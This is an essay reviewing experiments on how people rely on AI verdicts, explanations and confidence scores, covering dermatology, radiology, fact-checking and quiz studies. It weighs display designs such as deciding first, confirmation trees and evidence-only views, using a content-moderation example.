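Each participant judged 12 images with and without the AI, which was right about ten of them and wrong about two. All participants saw its verdict. Depending on their group, they saw it with only a confidence score, with a heat map of the areas that influenced it, with similar images that had the same diagnosis, or with a written explanation. Compared with working alone, their accuracy changed by these percentage points:

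| What laypeople saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanations produced the largest gain and the largest loss. After adjustment, they did an estimated 4.8 points more harm than the plain verdict, but the interval runs from 0.3 to 9.3, so the size of the extra harm is uncertain.

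Since the AI was right five times out of six, the text still came out ahead overall, with an average gain of 7.7 points against 4.8 for the plain verdict, although final accuracy did not differ significantly between the displays. How accurate the AI must be for this to hold is easy to estimate. According to the table, the text added 4.8 points to the effect of a plain verdict when the AI was right (13.4 − 8.6) and took away 6.5 when it was wrong (21.1 − 14.6). If a is the AI's accuracy, the gain and the loss balance when

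4.8 × a = 6.5 × (1 − a)

which gives an accuracy of about 58%. The previous section's example of a queue of hard posts, on which the AI was right 60% of the time, sits almost exactly at that point. This assumes that people would respond in the same way to a less accurate AI, which they might not if they noticed its errors. But it shows why an explanation that helps across all posts might do nothing for the posts that reach a reviewer.

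Xu and colleagues attribute the effect of the text partly to its fluency, which they say can create an "illusion of understanding". An image classifier produced the verdicts, and a separate language model, GPT-4V, then wrote reasons for them, including the wrong ones. GPT-4V rarely invented features of the lesion and more often applied vague criteria to ambiguous images. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other. That reason was plausible to someone who doesn't know how irregular a harmless mole can be.

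When the AI was right, laypeople also gained more from texts that dermatologists had rated as poor than from poor heat maps or poor sets of similar images. This suggests that a text could persuade them without being good, but it doesn't show that fluency was the reason. The texts also named specific features, which the other displays did not, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to the model may have encouraged a confident tone. A direct test of fluency would present the same content in smooth and in clumsy prose.

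In a second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the disease in an image. Without the AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The AI raised this by an average of 21.5 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points with a plain verdict and 17.7 with a written explanation, but this difference could be due to chance. Wrong verdicts barely changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians resisted the AI's errors.

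That conclusion is less secure because the physicians' accuracy was low to begin with, and wrong advice lowers accuracy only when it replaces a right answer. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have been misled without any drop in her score.

A comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence that expertise helps, because the students had the same task. More of them were "deferential", which Xu and colleagues define as being right only when the AI was right. That label has a similar weakness, because it also covers anyone who ignores the AI but cannot diagnose the two or three images it got wrong. This may partly explain why deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any advice.

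Written explanations had one clear benefit for physicians, whose confidence correlated with their accuracy at 0.49 with the text and 0.08 without the AI. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by the lead author's university department, Columbia DBMI, Xu explains that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, whereas for less experienced users the explanation may become part of the evidence. This seems plausible, and it would also apply to a new moderator who has seen few graphic posts.

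The study also varied when participants saw the AI's suggestion. Some answered before seeing it and again afterwards. Others answered while it was on screen and again after it disappeared. Final accuracy did not differ between the two orders for laypeople or physicians. When the suggestion came first, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 percentage points higher among laypeople, which was not statistically significant, and 19 points higher among physicians who read written explanations.

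Columbia DBMI's statement that clinicians who saw the AI first were "noticeably more likely to defer to it" is stronger than the evidence allows. The physicians were split among eight combinations of display and order, with about 19 in each, so a rise of 19 percentage points amounts to three or four people. The main text of the preprint reports no significance test for this rise.

### When checking is worth the effort

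A persuasive reason does harm mainly when reviewers accept it without comparing it with the post, and they may skip this comparison because it takes time and attention. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they stand to gain from it, and that overreliance results from this choice, so it should change when the effort or the gain changes.

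In its simplest form, the idea is that a reviewer checks a verdict when

p × L > c

Here p is the chance she sees that the verdict is wrong, L is the loss if she accepts a wrong verdict, and c is the cost of checking, in the same units as L. Suppose she thinks the AI is wrong one time in five, a mistake would cost 10, and checking costs 3. The expected loss from accepting the verdict is 2, so she doesn't check. An explanation can change this in two opposite ways:

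| Screen | p | L | c | p × L | Does she check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | 0.20 | 10 | 3 | 2 | no |
| With a reason that makes checking easier | 0.20 | 10 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| With a reason that also makes her trust the AI more | 0.05 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | no |

In the last row, checking is as easy as in the second row, but she no longer thinks she needs to. She would be right not to check if the AI were wrong only one time in twenty, but if it is still wrong one time in five, skipping the check saves her 1 per post and loses her 2 on average.

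The inequality assumes that a check always reveals an error. If a check reveals an error only with probability q, the condition becomes p × q × L > c. A one-sided reason can lower q by drawing the reviewer's attention to evidence that supports the verdict. If she would catch only 40% of errors, the expected benefit of checking in the second row falls from 2 to 0.8, which is less than the cost of 1. Even if she checked, she would miss 60% of the errors.

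L is also the loss as the reviewer experiences it. A wrongful removal harms the witness, but checking takes the reviewer's own time. If her employer measures only how many posts she clears in an hour, she may skip checks that would be worthwhile for everyone else involved.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who tried to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. As in earlier studies, explanations did not reduce overreliance when the mazes were easy. They did reduce it when the mazes were harder and solving one alone took much more effort than using the explanation. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to understand, and overreliance also fell when people earned more for a correct answer. In the last experiment, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to understand and on explanations for hard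 mazes.

This could explain why these results differ from the earlier ones. Reading an argument about an LSAT question takes about as much work as thinking about the question, so an explanation saves a careful person little effort and gives a hurried one a reason to agree. A maze is an unusually favourable case, however, because anyone can confirm a route by tracing it. A reviewer has no similar way to check whether a poster "seems to be documenting an event". The reviewer can confirm that the caption condemns the attack, but not that this is enough to keep the image.

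People also skip explanations they see no need for. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, analysed data from 283 online participants who predicted whether university students would drop out. They answered first and then saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation. In 44.8% of cases they spent less than five seconds on it. In part of the study, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the incorrect option, and 87% of those shown it did not follow it.

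Some of the 87% may have read the instruction and taken it for a mistake. More importantly, all of them had already given the same answer as the AI. Across the whole study, people took about 54% as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with them. Agreement lowers p, so the inequality predicts that they will read less. In the previous section's first example, agreement lowers the chance of error from 20% to about 10%. Skimming is therefore sensible in most such cases, but it means explanations offer little protection when the reviewer and the AI make the same mistake.

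### When an explanation replaces the evidence

A reviewer can check an AI's verdict against its explanation or against the evidence, and having one may reduce her use of the other. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this in a fact-checking experiment, reported in *Show me the evidence* and in the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. The 208 participants each assessed eight claims, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. They saw an AI's verdict with a certainty score and could click to open two evidence documents. One group also read reasons for the verdict, another read reasons for the AI's certainty or uncertainty, and a third got no reasons. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

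Explanations replaced some of people's checking of the evidence. People who saw no reasons were much more likely to open all the evidence (83%) than people who read reasons for the verdict (57%) or for the uncertainty (55%). But reliance on the AI did not differ reliably between the groups. People used wrong predictions 35.5% of the time without reasons, 39.5% with reasons for the verdict, and 32.1% with reasons for the uncertainty.

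One possible reason is that the evidence was easy to reach. In earlier studies that linked to outside sources, people followed the links only 10% to 28% of the time, whereas nearly two-thirds of Warren's participants opened both documents for every claim. Some said they spotted errors in the AI's logic by comparing its explanation with the documents.

The option to answer "do more research" may also have made participants less likely to accept wrong verdicts, since they did not have to do the research. I expect more acceptance of wrong verdicts in a real queue, where sending a post for further investigation uses up someone's time.

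### Explanations that helped people catch errors

The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, which used the same kind of logic question as Bansal and colleagues. They gave 80 students ten LSAT questions each, with answers from ChatGPT-5 that were right on six and wrong on four. The students saw the answer alone, or with the model's explanation, a human expert's explanation taken from Bansal's study, or the model's probability for each option.

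| What students saw | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The model's explanations raised both columns, whereas a general increase in deference would have raised the first and lowered the second. Students who read the explanations outperformed the model, which was right 60% of the time, but they still missed more than half of its errors.

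The explanations of wrong answers may have helped students find the right ones by laying out the argument in enough detail for them to notice a bad step and compare it with the question. Cohen and colleagues point out that the questions and explanations were both in words. In their visual puzzles, readers had to translate a description back into shapes, and written explanations did not improve on the answer alone. In a puzzle experiment with 100 students, those who read the written explanations corrected the AI's errors 16.2% of the time, the lowest rate of any display, though the differences between displays were not statistically significant.

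The LSAT result deserves weight because the gain in accuracy was large, but it comes from 20 students per group and four wrong answers each. Cohen and colleagues also report identical test statistics for the differences in corrections and in overall accuracy. One of the two may be a mistake, so the evidence for better error correction is less certain than the evidence for better accuracy.

Explanations have also helped experts. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed lesions with AI predictions alone and with explanations added. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and harmless lesions, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% with explanations. Individually, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. The gain may have come from accepting more of the AI's correct answers rather than from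 catching more of its errors.

Explanations may work best when they cite specific details of the case. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players in a tournament with 16 AI systems. In one part of the game, a team gave its own answer, saw answers from two AI systems with explanations and confidence scores, and then chose a final answer. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question improved appropriate switching by 12%. One team switched to a correct answer because an explanation referred to the wording of the question.

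This result is observational. Each system wrote its own explanations, and a system that cites clues may simply be better at quizzes. Gor and colleagues also compared which features of an explanation predicted that an answer was right and which predicted that players would choose it. Coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question, both as rated by a language model, predicted a right answer. Quotation marks and wording similar to the question had more influence on players. Grounding in the evidence was the only feature among the leading predictors of both.

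A reviewer should therefore check whether a quotation supports the verdict, as well as whether the explanation includes one. The explanation may accurately quote the witness's caption condemning the attack, but the quotation supports "leave up" only if the platform makes an exception for such posts. An accurately quoted rule could also persuade a reviewer even if it doesn't support the verdict.

### What a confidence score adds

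A confidence score is an estimate of p in the inequality. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the verdicts are right, so that verdicts marked 84%, for example, are right 84% of the time. With a loss of 10 and a checking cost of 1, a reviewer with calibrated scores should check any verdict marked below 90%. She would check the witness's post at 84% and accept another at 97%, which focuses her effort on the verdicts most likely to be wrong. An explanation can't be translated into a value of p so simply.

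Scores can help in practice. They did as well as explanations in Bansal's experiments, and accuracy ratings improved diagnoses in the physicians' trial described earlier. But the reviewer also has to compare the score with how sure she is of her own answer. Cohen's puzzle solvers took their own confidence into account. When the AI contradicted them, they adopted its answer 81.8% of the time if they had been least confident and 35.9% if they had been most confident. An explanation that raises confidence without raising accuracy would distort this comparison.

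People may also not use all the information in a score. In the puzzle experiment with 100 students, those who saw the AI's probabilities were right 60.5% of the time. Cohen and colleagues then applied a simple policy to the same students' answers. It accepted the AI's answer when the AI gave its top choice a much higher probability than the next one, and otherwise kept the student's answer. This policy would have been right 69.5% of the time, though they devised it after the experiment and would need to test it on new participants.

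Confidence scores help reviewers only if they track whether the AI is right, and people seem to follow them even when they don't. Warren and colleagues balanced their eight claims so that high and low certainty were equally common among right and wrong predictions, which meant the score carried no information about whether the AI was right. Participants could not have known this, and they used the AI's prediction 62.6% of the time when certainty was high and 46.5% when it was low. In a real system with uncalibrated scores, reviewers who behaved the same way would check the wrong cases.

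The meaning of the number can also be unclear. In the windmill example, the AI judged the claim to be false "with 31% certainty". The figure came from a measure of how concentrated the model's predictions were, which most people would not expect a percentage to mean. If 31% were the probability that the verdict was right, the claim would more likely be true, and the AI should have given the opposite verdict.

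A confidence score is useful only if it falls when the AI is likely to be wrong, but language models can also give wrong answers very high scores. On the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave its chosen option a very high probability even when that option was incorrect, and students who saw the probabilities did no better than those who saw only the answer. In the visual puzzles, a different model spread its probabilities more widely, and students who saw them corrected 37.5% of its errors. This was the highest rate of any display, though it could again be due to chance.

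Comparing the scores of two systems is riskier still. One question in the quiz tournament asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and another answered nitrogen with 87%. Nitrogen was right, so a team that followed the higher score would have lost the points. Teams decided by confidence scores in only 2.2% of decisions, and they were right in 52.3% of those. They may have done this mostly when they had nothing else to go on, so the 52.3% doesn't show how well the scores would have worked on easier questions.

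The witness's post poses a different problem, because the meaning of its score depends on what the model learned to predict. If the model learned from past moderation decisions, 84% is at best the chance that earlier reviewers would have left the image up. The platform could compare the model's scores with those decisions and find them perfectly calibrated. But if those reviewers were careless about graphic images or worked under a different rule, the chance that "leave up" is right could be much lower than 84%.

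## Having the reviewer decide before seeing the AI's view

Verdicts, reasons and confidence scores can all mislead a reviewer, and one way to limit their influence is to delay them. The judge-advisor sequence, which researchers use to measure influence, can also serve as an everyday working procedure. For the witness's post it would go like this:

1. The reviewer sees the image, the caption, the account and the platform's rules, but nothing from the AI.
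2. She records a provisional decision, "remove", and how sure she is, say 70%. She can't change this record later.
3. The AI's view appears: "leave up", perhaps with reasons and a score.
4. She confirms "remove" or revises it, and the system saves her final decision next to the provisional one.

When a reviewer records a provisional decision before seeing the AI's view, the AI can influence only her final decision. It can't give her a starting point for the provisional one, cut her search short or lower her decision threshold, as recommendations did in Benk and Miller's experiment. The platform also gets a record of what its reviewers decide unaided.

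### What changed for radiologists who committed first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared this procedure with one in which the AI's view is visible from the start. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding and put a red flag on those that scored 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight saw it only after making their own diagnoses, which they could then change.

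| | Saw the AI immediately | Committed first |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Marked a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Wanted a second opinion on a finding they had marked and the AI had not flagged | 11% | 6% |
| Called the AI useful | 36% of images | 17% of images |

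The two accuracy rows cover only the findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least. The answers counted as correct came from a majority vote of 10 to 13 other radiologists, which is a weak standard where experts often disagree.

Radiologists who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's view agreed with it less, and did slightly worse when it was right and slightly better when it was wrong. With so few participants, the second difference could easily be chance. Over all findings, the two groups were about equally accurate, at 90% and 91%, and the AI alone reached 94%.

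The eight who committed first changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional diagnoses, and in 47 of those changes they added a finding that the AI had flagged. The AI flagged about 1,160 findings in all, so seeing the flags raised the share of flagged findings they marked by about 4 percentage points, from roughly 61% to 65%. If the other eleven would also have marked 61% without help, seeing the flags immediately raised their share by 10 points, and committing first cut the AI's influence by more than half.

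Most of the difference came from minor findings. When the AI flagged something critical to the animal's health, radiologists marked it in 67% of cases if they saw the flag immediately and in 65% if they made their own decision first. They may have examined critical findings carefully whether or not they could see the AI's flag.

The form's design may also have mattered. Every answer was preset to "no", so a radiologist could record a finding as absent without having considered it. A moderation screen that uses this procedure should start with no answer selected, or some provisional decisions will just be defaults that reviewers left unchanged.

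Radiologists who committed first also seem to have treated disagreement with the AI as less of a warning. When they marked a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, 9% wanted a colleague's opinion, compared with 22% of those who had seen the AI's view immediately. These figures are uncertain because some participants never asked for a second opinion. But a reviewer who has finished with a case may well be less willing to reopen it, and whether the reviewer consults a colleague could matter a great deal to the witness.

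An earlier experiment with laypeople, reported in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), also found that deciding first reduces reliance on wrong advice. The paper studied cognitive forcing functions, which are display features that push people to think about a problem before they accept an answer. Deciding first is one such function, and others show the AI's view only on request or after a delay. According to Fogliato and colleagues, Buçinca's team found that forcing functions also made people trust the AI less and want to work with it less.

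The radiologists had a similar reaction. Those who committed to an answer first rated the AI 2.5 out of 7 on average for helping them work faster, compared with 4.2 among those who saw its view immediately. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but times varied so much that the study could have missed a difference of a minute. Even if the procedure takes no extra time, reviewers' dislike of it is a practical problem. A moderator who resents the extra step could enter any provisional answer just to see the AI's, which would make the platform's record of unaided decisions worthless.

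### Whether reviewers choose better

When reviewers agree with the AI less often, their decisions improve only if most of the verdicts they stop accepting are wrong. Guo and colleagues examined this by reanalysing a 2021 experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, in which laypeople predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Some participants saw a statistical model's prediction together with the defendant's profile. Others made their own prediction before seeing the model's, and could then revise it. Fogliato and colleagues had found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups.

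In the study, people who made their own prediction before seeing the model's lost less from following the model too often or too seldom. But they lost slightly more from following it in the wrong cases, so predicting first did not help them tell good advice from bad. The comparison requires an estimate of what each person would have decided alone, which people who saw the model's prediction immediately never recorded.

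Similarly, the more recent *Nature Medicine* study of skin lesions found no difference in final accuracy between the two orders. This is unsurprising, because changing the order gives the reviewer no new information about when the AI is wrong.

Having the reviewer decide first makes her state how sure she is before the AI can affect her confidence. If her confidence is justified, she should keep her answer when her confidence in it exceeds the AI's accuracy on posts of that kind, as shown earlier. The students who solved puzzles in Cohen and colleagues' study seemed to use their confidence this way. In the 206 cases where the AI contradicted them, each additional point of confidence on a five-point scale reduced the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 42% (interval 25% to 55%). A student with an 80% chance of switching would have a 70% chance if she were one point more confident.

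Cohen and colleagues' model took into account whether the student and the AI were right, so the result isn't explained by confident students being right more often. The more confident of two students with equally wrong answers was less likely to accept a correction. These students were fairly confident on average but solved little more than a third of the puzzles alone, so many were overconfident. The analysis was exploratory and covered 27 people. All answered before seeing the AI's view, so it can't show whether writing down a confidence rating makes people more stubborn.

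A platform that records reviewers' confidence can at least check it against their accuracy. Suppose a reviewer is right on only 60% of the posts where she says she is 90% sure, and the AI is right on 80% of those posts. She should then defer to the AI in many cases where she now keeps her own answer, but she is unlikely to discover this without seeing her own record.

### Whether people cling to a first answer

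The radiologists who committed first kept their own diagnosis in about 95% of the cases where it differed from the AI's. By the majority-vote standard, they should have switched more often. The AI was 4 percentage points more accurate than they were, and their final diagnoses differed from the AI's on 11% of findings. Since each finding had only two possible answers, the AI was right in about two-thirds of those disagreements.

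One explanation is self-anchoring, in which people stay close to their own first judgement. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, tested for this in a randomised trial without any AI. Scientists often complain that reviewers barely change their scores after reading a reply to their criticisms. The team asked 108 computer scientists, mostly doctoral students, to review an invented paper. The invented paper's main result was an animated graph that ended by showing a large improvement, from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale.

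Half of the participants saw the working animated graph, and the others saw a frozen frame that showed an improvement of only 0.02. After the second group had submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, showed them the working graph and invited them to revise. The fault was not the fault of the paper's authors, so reviewers had no reason to hold the weaker result against them. If people cling to their first answers, the revised scores should have stayed below those of the participants who saw the working graph from the start.

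| Average score | Frozen graph, before correction | Frozen graph, after correction | Working graph throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the evaluation (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |

The revised scores did not differ significantly from those of participants who had seen the working graph throughout. For the evaluation score, the gap disappeared, and the interval excludes a gap as large as the one before the correction. The evidence is weaker for the overall score, because its interval includes a gap that large, so participants may still have clung somewhat to their first scores. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scores varied more than they had planned for, which made an effect harder to detect.

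Of the 54 people who first saw the frozen graph, 28 changed no scores, yet the group's averages ended up close to those of the other participants. A low rate of revision alone is therefore poor evidence of self-anchoring, because many people may reasonably decide that the new information doesn't change their assessment.

The peer reviewers and the radiologists also received different kinds of information. The peer reviewers learned a fact they had lacked and could not dispute, whereas the radiologists learned that an AI disagreed with them about an image they had already examined. If this explains why the results differed, a reviewer who has decided to remove the witness's post may revise more readily when she sees a news report confirming the attack than when she sees only the AI's recommendation to leave the post up. Neither experiment compared the effects of these two kinds of information.

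Reviewers may also have practical reasons to keep their first answer. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, define a counterfactual miss as a bad decision that the person would have got right without the AI. They argue that these misses can harm organisations more than ordinary mistakes do. In their hypothetical figures for cancer screening, the clinic loses 10 units for a missed cancer, and another 30 if an inquiry finds that the doctor would have caught it without the AI.

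An inquiry can rarely establish what a reviewer would have decided alone, but a provisional decision saved before she sees the AI's view gives a good indication. If she then switches from "remove" to "leave up" and turns out to be wrong, the record shows that she gave up the right answer, whereas sticking with a wrong answer is an ordinary mistake. An employer who punishes wrong switches more severely gives her a reason to ignore the AI even when it is probably right.

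### Independent judgments and a second person

These difficulties all arise in the last step, when the reviewer has to choose between her own answer and the AI's. Berger and colleagues propose a procedure, called a hybrid confirmation tree, that leaves this step out. The reviewer and the AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides.

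Let p be the first reviewer's accuracy, a the AI's accuracy, and t the second person's accuracy on the disputed cases. If the reviewer's and the AI's errors are independent and there are two possible answers, then:

accuracy = p × a + [p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × a] × t

The first term covers the cases that the reviewer and the AI both get right, and the square brackets contain the share on which they disagree. With a reviewer who is right 70% of the time, an AI at 80% and a second person also at 70%, this gives:

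0.56 + 0.38 × 0.70 = 0.826

The procedure is right on 82.6% of posts, compared with 70% for the reviewer alone and 80% for the AI alone. It requires a second person for 38% of posts. The AI is right on 63% of these disputed posts, so the procedure beats the AI alone only if the second person is right on more of them than that.

The same reviewer would do worse with the AI as an adviser. If she adopted right advice 34% of the time and resisted wrong advice 80% of the time, the rates in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, her accuracy would be 0.56 + 0.24 × 0.34 + 0.14 × 0.80, or about 75%.

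Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on those datasets by combining each AI answer with the answers of every possible pair of people who had judged the case unaided. The procedure was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. But nobody actually worked under the procedure, so the result doesn't show how reviewers would behave if they knew a colleague would settle disagreements.

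The choice of second person made a large difference. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, the least accurate third of people did 17 points better than with AI advice when someone from the most accurate third settled their disagreements, but about one point worse when the second person was also from the least accurate third. In a task on fake hotel reviews, where people were right only 51% of the time, the procedure did worse than some forms of AI advice with explanations, because a second person who is nearly guessing adds little.

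It was also about 12 percentage points less accurate than people with AI advice when the AI was wrong, though about 10 points more accurate when the AI was right. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses. They might not in a queue of posts that the AI gets wrong more often.

The second person agreed with the AI in 71% of disagreements where the AI was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong. If errors were independent, the two figures should be about equal. The gap suggests that people tend to get the same cases wrong as the AI.

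In practice, the procedure did about as well on average as simply following the AI, which is less impressive than the formula suggests. The AI was right in about 21 of the 34 disagreements in every hundred cases, and at the rates above the second person would also get about 21 of them right. The procedure did do better than people who received the AI's advice, and unlike full automation it keeps a person involved in every decision.

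One source of correlated errors can be overlap between the AI's mistakes and the first reviewer's. In the earlier example, both were wrong on 12 posts in a hundred instead of 6. They then agree on the right answer for 62 posts and disagree on 26. The second person sees only those 26, so the 12 shared errors go uncorrected. If the second person gets 70% of the 26 right, the total is 62 + 26 × 0.70, or about 80%, which is only slightly better than the AI alone.

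The two people may also share mistakes, for instance because the same supervisor trained them. Suppose the AI's errors are independent again, but both people are wrong on 15 posts in a hundred instead of 9. The second person is then right on 79% of the posts the first got right and 50% of those the first got wrong. The total becomes 56 + 14 × 0.79 + 24 × 0.50, or about 79%, which is slightly worse than the AI alone.

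These calculations also depend on what the second person sees. In Berger and colleagues' data, she had seen only the case and did not know that anyone disagreed about it. If a platform shows her that the reviewer chose to remove the post and the AI chose to leave it up, she is again weighing advice, now from two sources, and the 82.6% no longer applies. Putting the post in her ordinary queue, unmarked, would match the tested procedure most closely. Telling her that the post is disputed, without saying who gave which answer, might make her more careful, but these data can't show whether it would.

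Even when a post is unmarked, two moderators are not fully independent of each other, because both have learned the same written rule against graphic violence. If whoever wrote the rule never considered posts by witnesses, both moderators may answer "remove" for that reason alone. They will then outvote the AI's "leave up", although their two votes reflect a single opinion.

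## Showing evidence without a verdict

When a reviewer decides first, she still sees the AI's verdict afterwards and has to choose between it and her own answer. A platform could instead withhold the verdict and have the AI only find evidence for the reviewer to judge. For the witness's post, the display might show a news report of the attack, the passages in it that match the image, and earlier posts from the same account. It would leave out the AI's answer of "leave up", its score of 84% and its reasons.

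Showing only the evidence could help even when the AI is wrong. An AI can find good sources but draw the wrong conclusion from them, and a reviewer who sees only the sources may still draw the right one.

### Ten versions of one assistant

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this idea at Google DeepMind on a fact-checking task. They used 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot had written for real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had judged whether each sentence was accurate, and their majority answer counted as correct.

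The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, that the team had trained for the task. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, quoted relevant passages, explained what they implied for each claim, and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. The confidence score was the share of runs that agreed with that verdict, and these scores were fairly well calibrated.

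The AI alone judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. The human raters, online workers not trained in fact-checking, were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while a majority vote of the raters reached 71.3%. Letting people decide these 280 sentences and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The team chose the 62% cut-off on the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

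Ten separate groups, with an average of 72 raters each, then worked on low-confidence sentences. One group had no help. The others saw different parts of the assistant's output:

- search results, meaning the AI's queries with links and short extracts
- evidence, meaning the quotations the AI had picked out, always shown with the search results
- reasoning about each claim
- judgments, meaning the AI's verdicts
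- the confidence score

One further group saw two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. All raters, including those without help, could also search the web themselves. On the 280 hardest sentences, three of the groups compare as follows:

| What raters saw | Accuracy overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
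| Evidence, reasoning and judgments | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. Jain and colleagues also give 69.3% for the unaided group in one place, but only 67.3% is consistent with the group's other two figures.

Showing evidence without a verdict helped raters when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. The fuller output helped more when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, raters did much worse than with no help. Adding a confidence score to the fuller output changed little. A verdict with only a confidence score also lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong. A verdict alone seemed to do so too, but that drop could be due to chance.

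Search results alone barely changed accuracy (68.7%), so the quotations probably made the difference. Raters who saw two opposing outputs were right 64.9% of the time, not significantly different from raters who had no help. They had about twice as much text to read as any other group and may have ignored it.

In these data, the harm from wrong verdicts with reasoning is well established, but the overall benefit of showing evidence is less certain. If evidence had no effect, a difference as large as the one observed would occur about 2% of the time. But the team compared nine displays with the unaided group, and if none of the nine had any effect, the chance that at least one would differ that much is nearly one in five. Evidence was also not significantly better overall than the fuller output.

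The task is also unusually well suited to showing evidence without a verdict, because a good quotation can settle whether a sentence is accurate. Evidence settles less when the reviewer has to decide how a rule applies. A news report can confirm that the attack on the witness happened, but the reviewer still has to decide whether the rule against graphic violence should apply to a witness.

### What practice changed

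The team repeated the evidence condition with more raters per sentence and took majority votes, which were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. With the AI deciding the rest, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when unaided raters judged the hard sentences.

However, those unaided raters had worked in the first wave of the study, and the repeat was open to everyone who had taken part before. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that some of the two-point gain may therefore come from practice.

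A later wave, which tested several displays at the same time with raters who by then had more experience, supports this suspicion. Without help, these raters were right on 74.1% of the hard sentences, slightly above what less experienced raters had achieved with evidence. Evidence no longer gave them a significant benefit, and seeing the AI's complete output, with judgments and confidence, significantly reduced their accuracy to 70.0%. When the AI decided the easier sentences and the raters' majority votes decided the hard ones, overall accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with evidence.

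Perhaps experienced raters find the same sources themselves and gain little from the AI's help. If so, an evidence-only display would help a new moderator more than one with months of experience. The result is also a reason to be cautious about any study in which people use a display for only an hour or two.

Offering raters more money helped less than giving them practice. In another part of the study, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. Among unaided raters, this raised accuracy on the sentences that the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%. But it did not stop raters who saw the AI's reasoning and judgments from accepting its wrong answers. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments, by contrast, higher rewards reduced overreliance. A bonus may have little effect if the AI's reasoning has already persuaded the rater that an error is very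 unlikely.

### Evaluative AI

The DeepMind display gave raters a list of quotations and left them to work out which answer each one supported. The computer scientist Tim Miller had proposed a more structured approach in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023). Most systems give an answer and then explain it, so the user can only accept or reject it. Miller calls his alternative evaluative AI. The user picks a possible answer to examine, and the system shows the evidence for and against it. The system can filter out unlikely answers or suggest new ones, but it doesn't have to recommend any.

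*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) describes Miller's own example, a system for diagnosing skin cancer. The system discards unlikely conditions and keeps a few plausible ones, such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma. For each, the doctor can see the evidence for and against it. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool of this kind for images of skin lesions.

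For the witness's post, the reviewer might select "remove" and see that the severe injuries count in favour of removal and the caption counts against it. She could then select "leave up" and see how the same facts count for and against leaving the post up.

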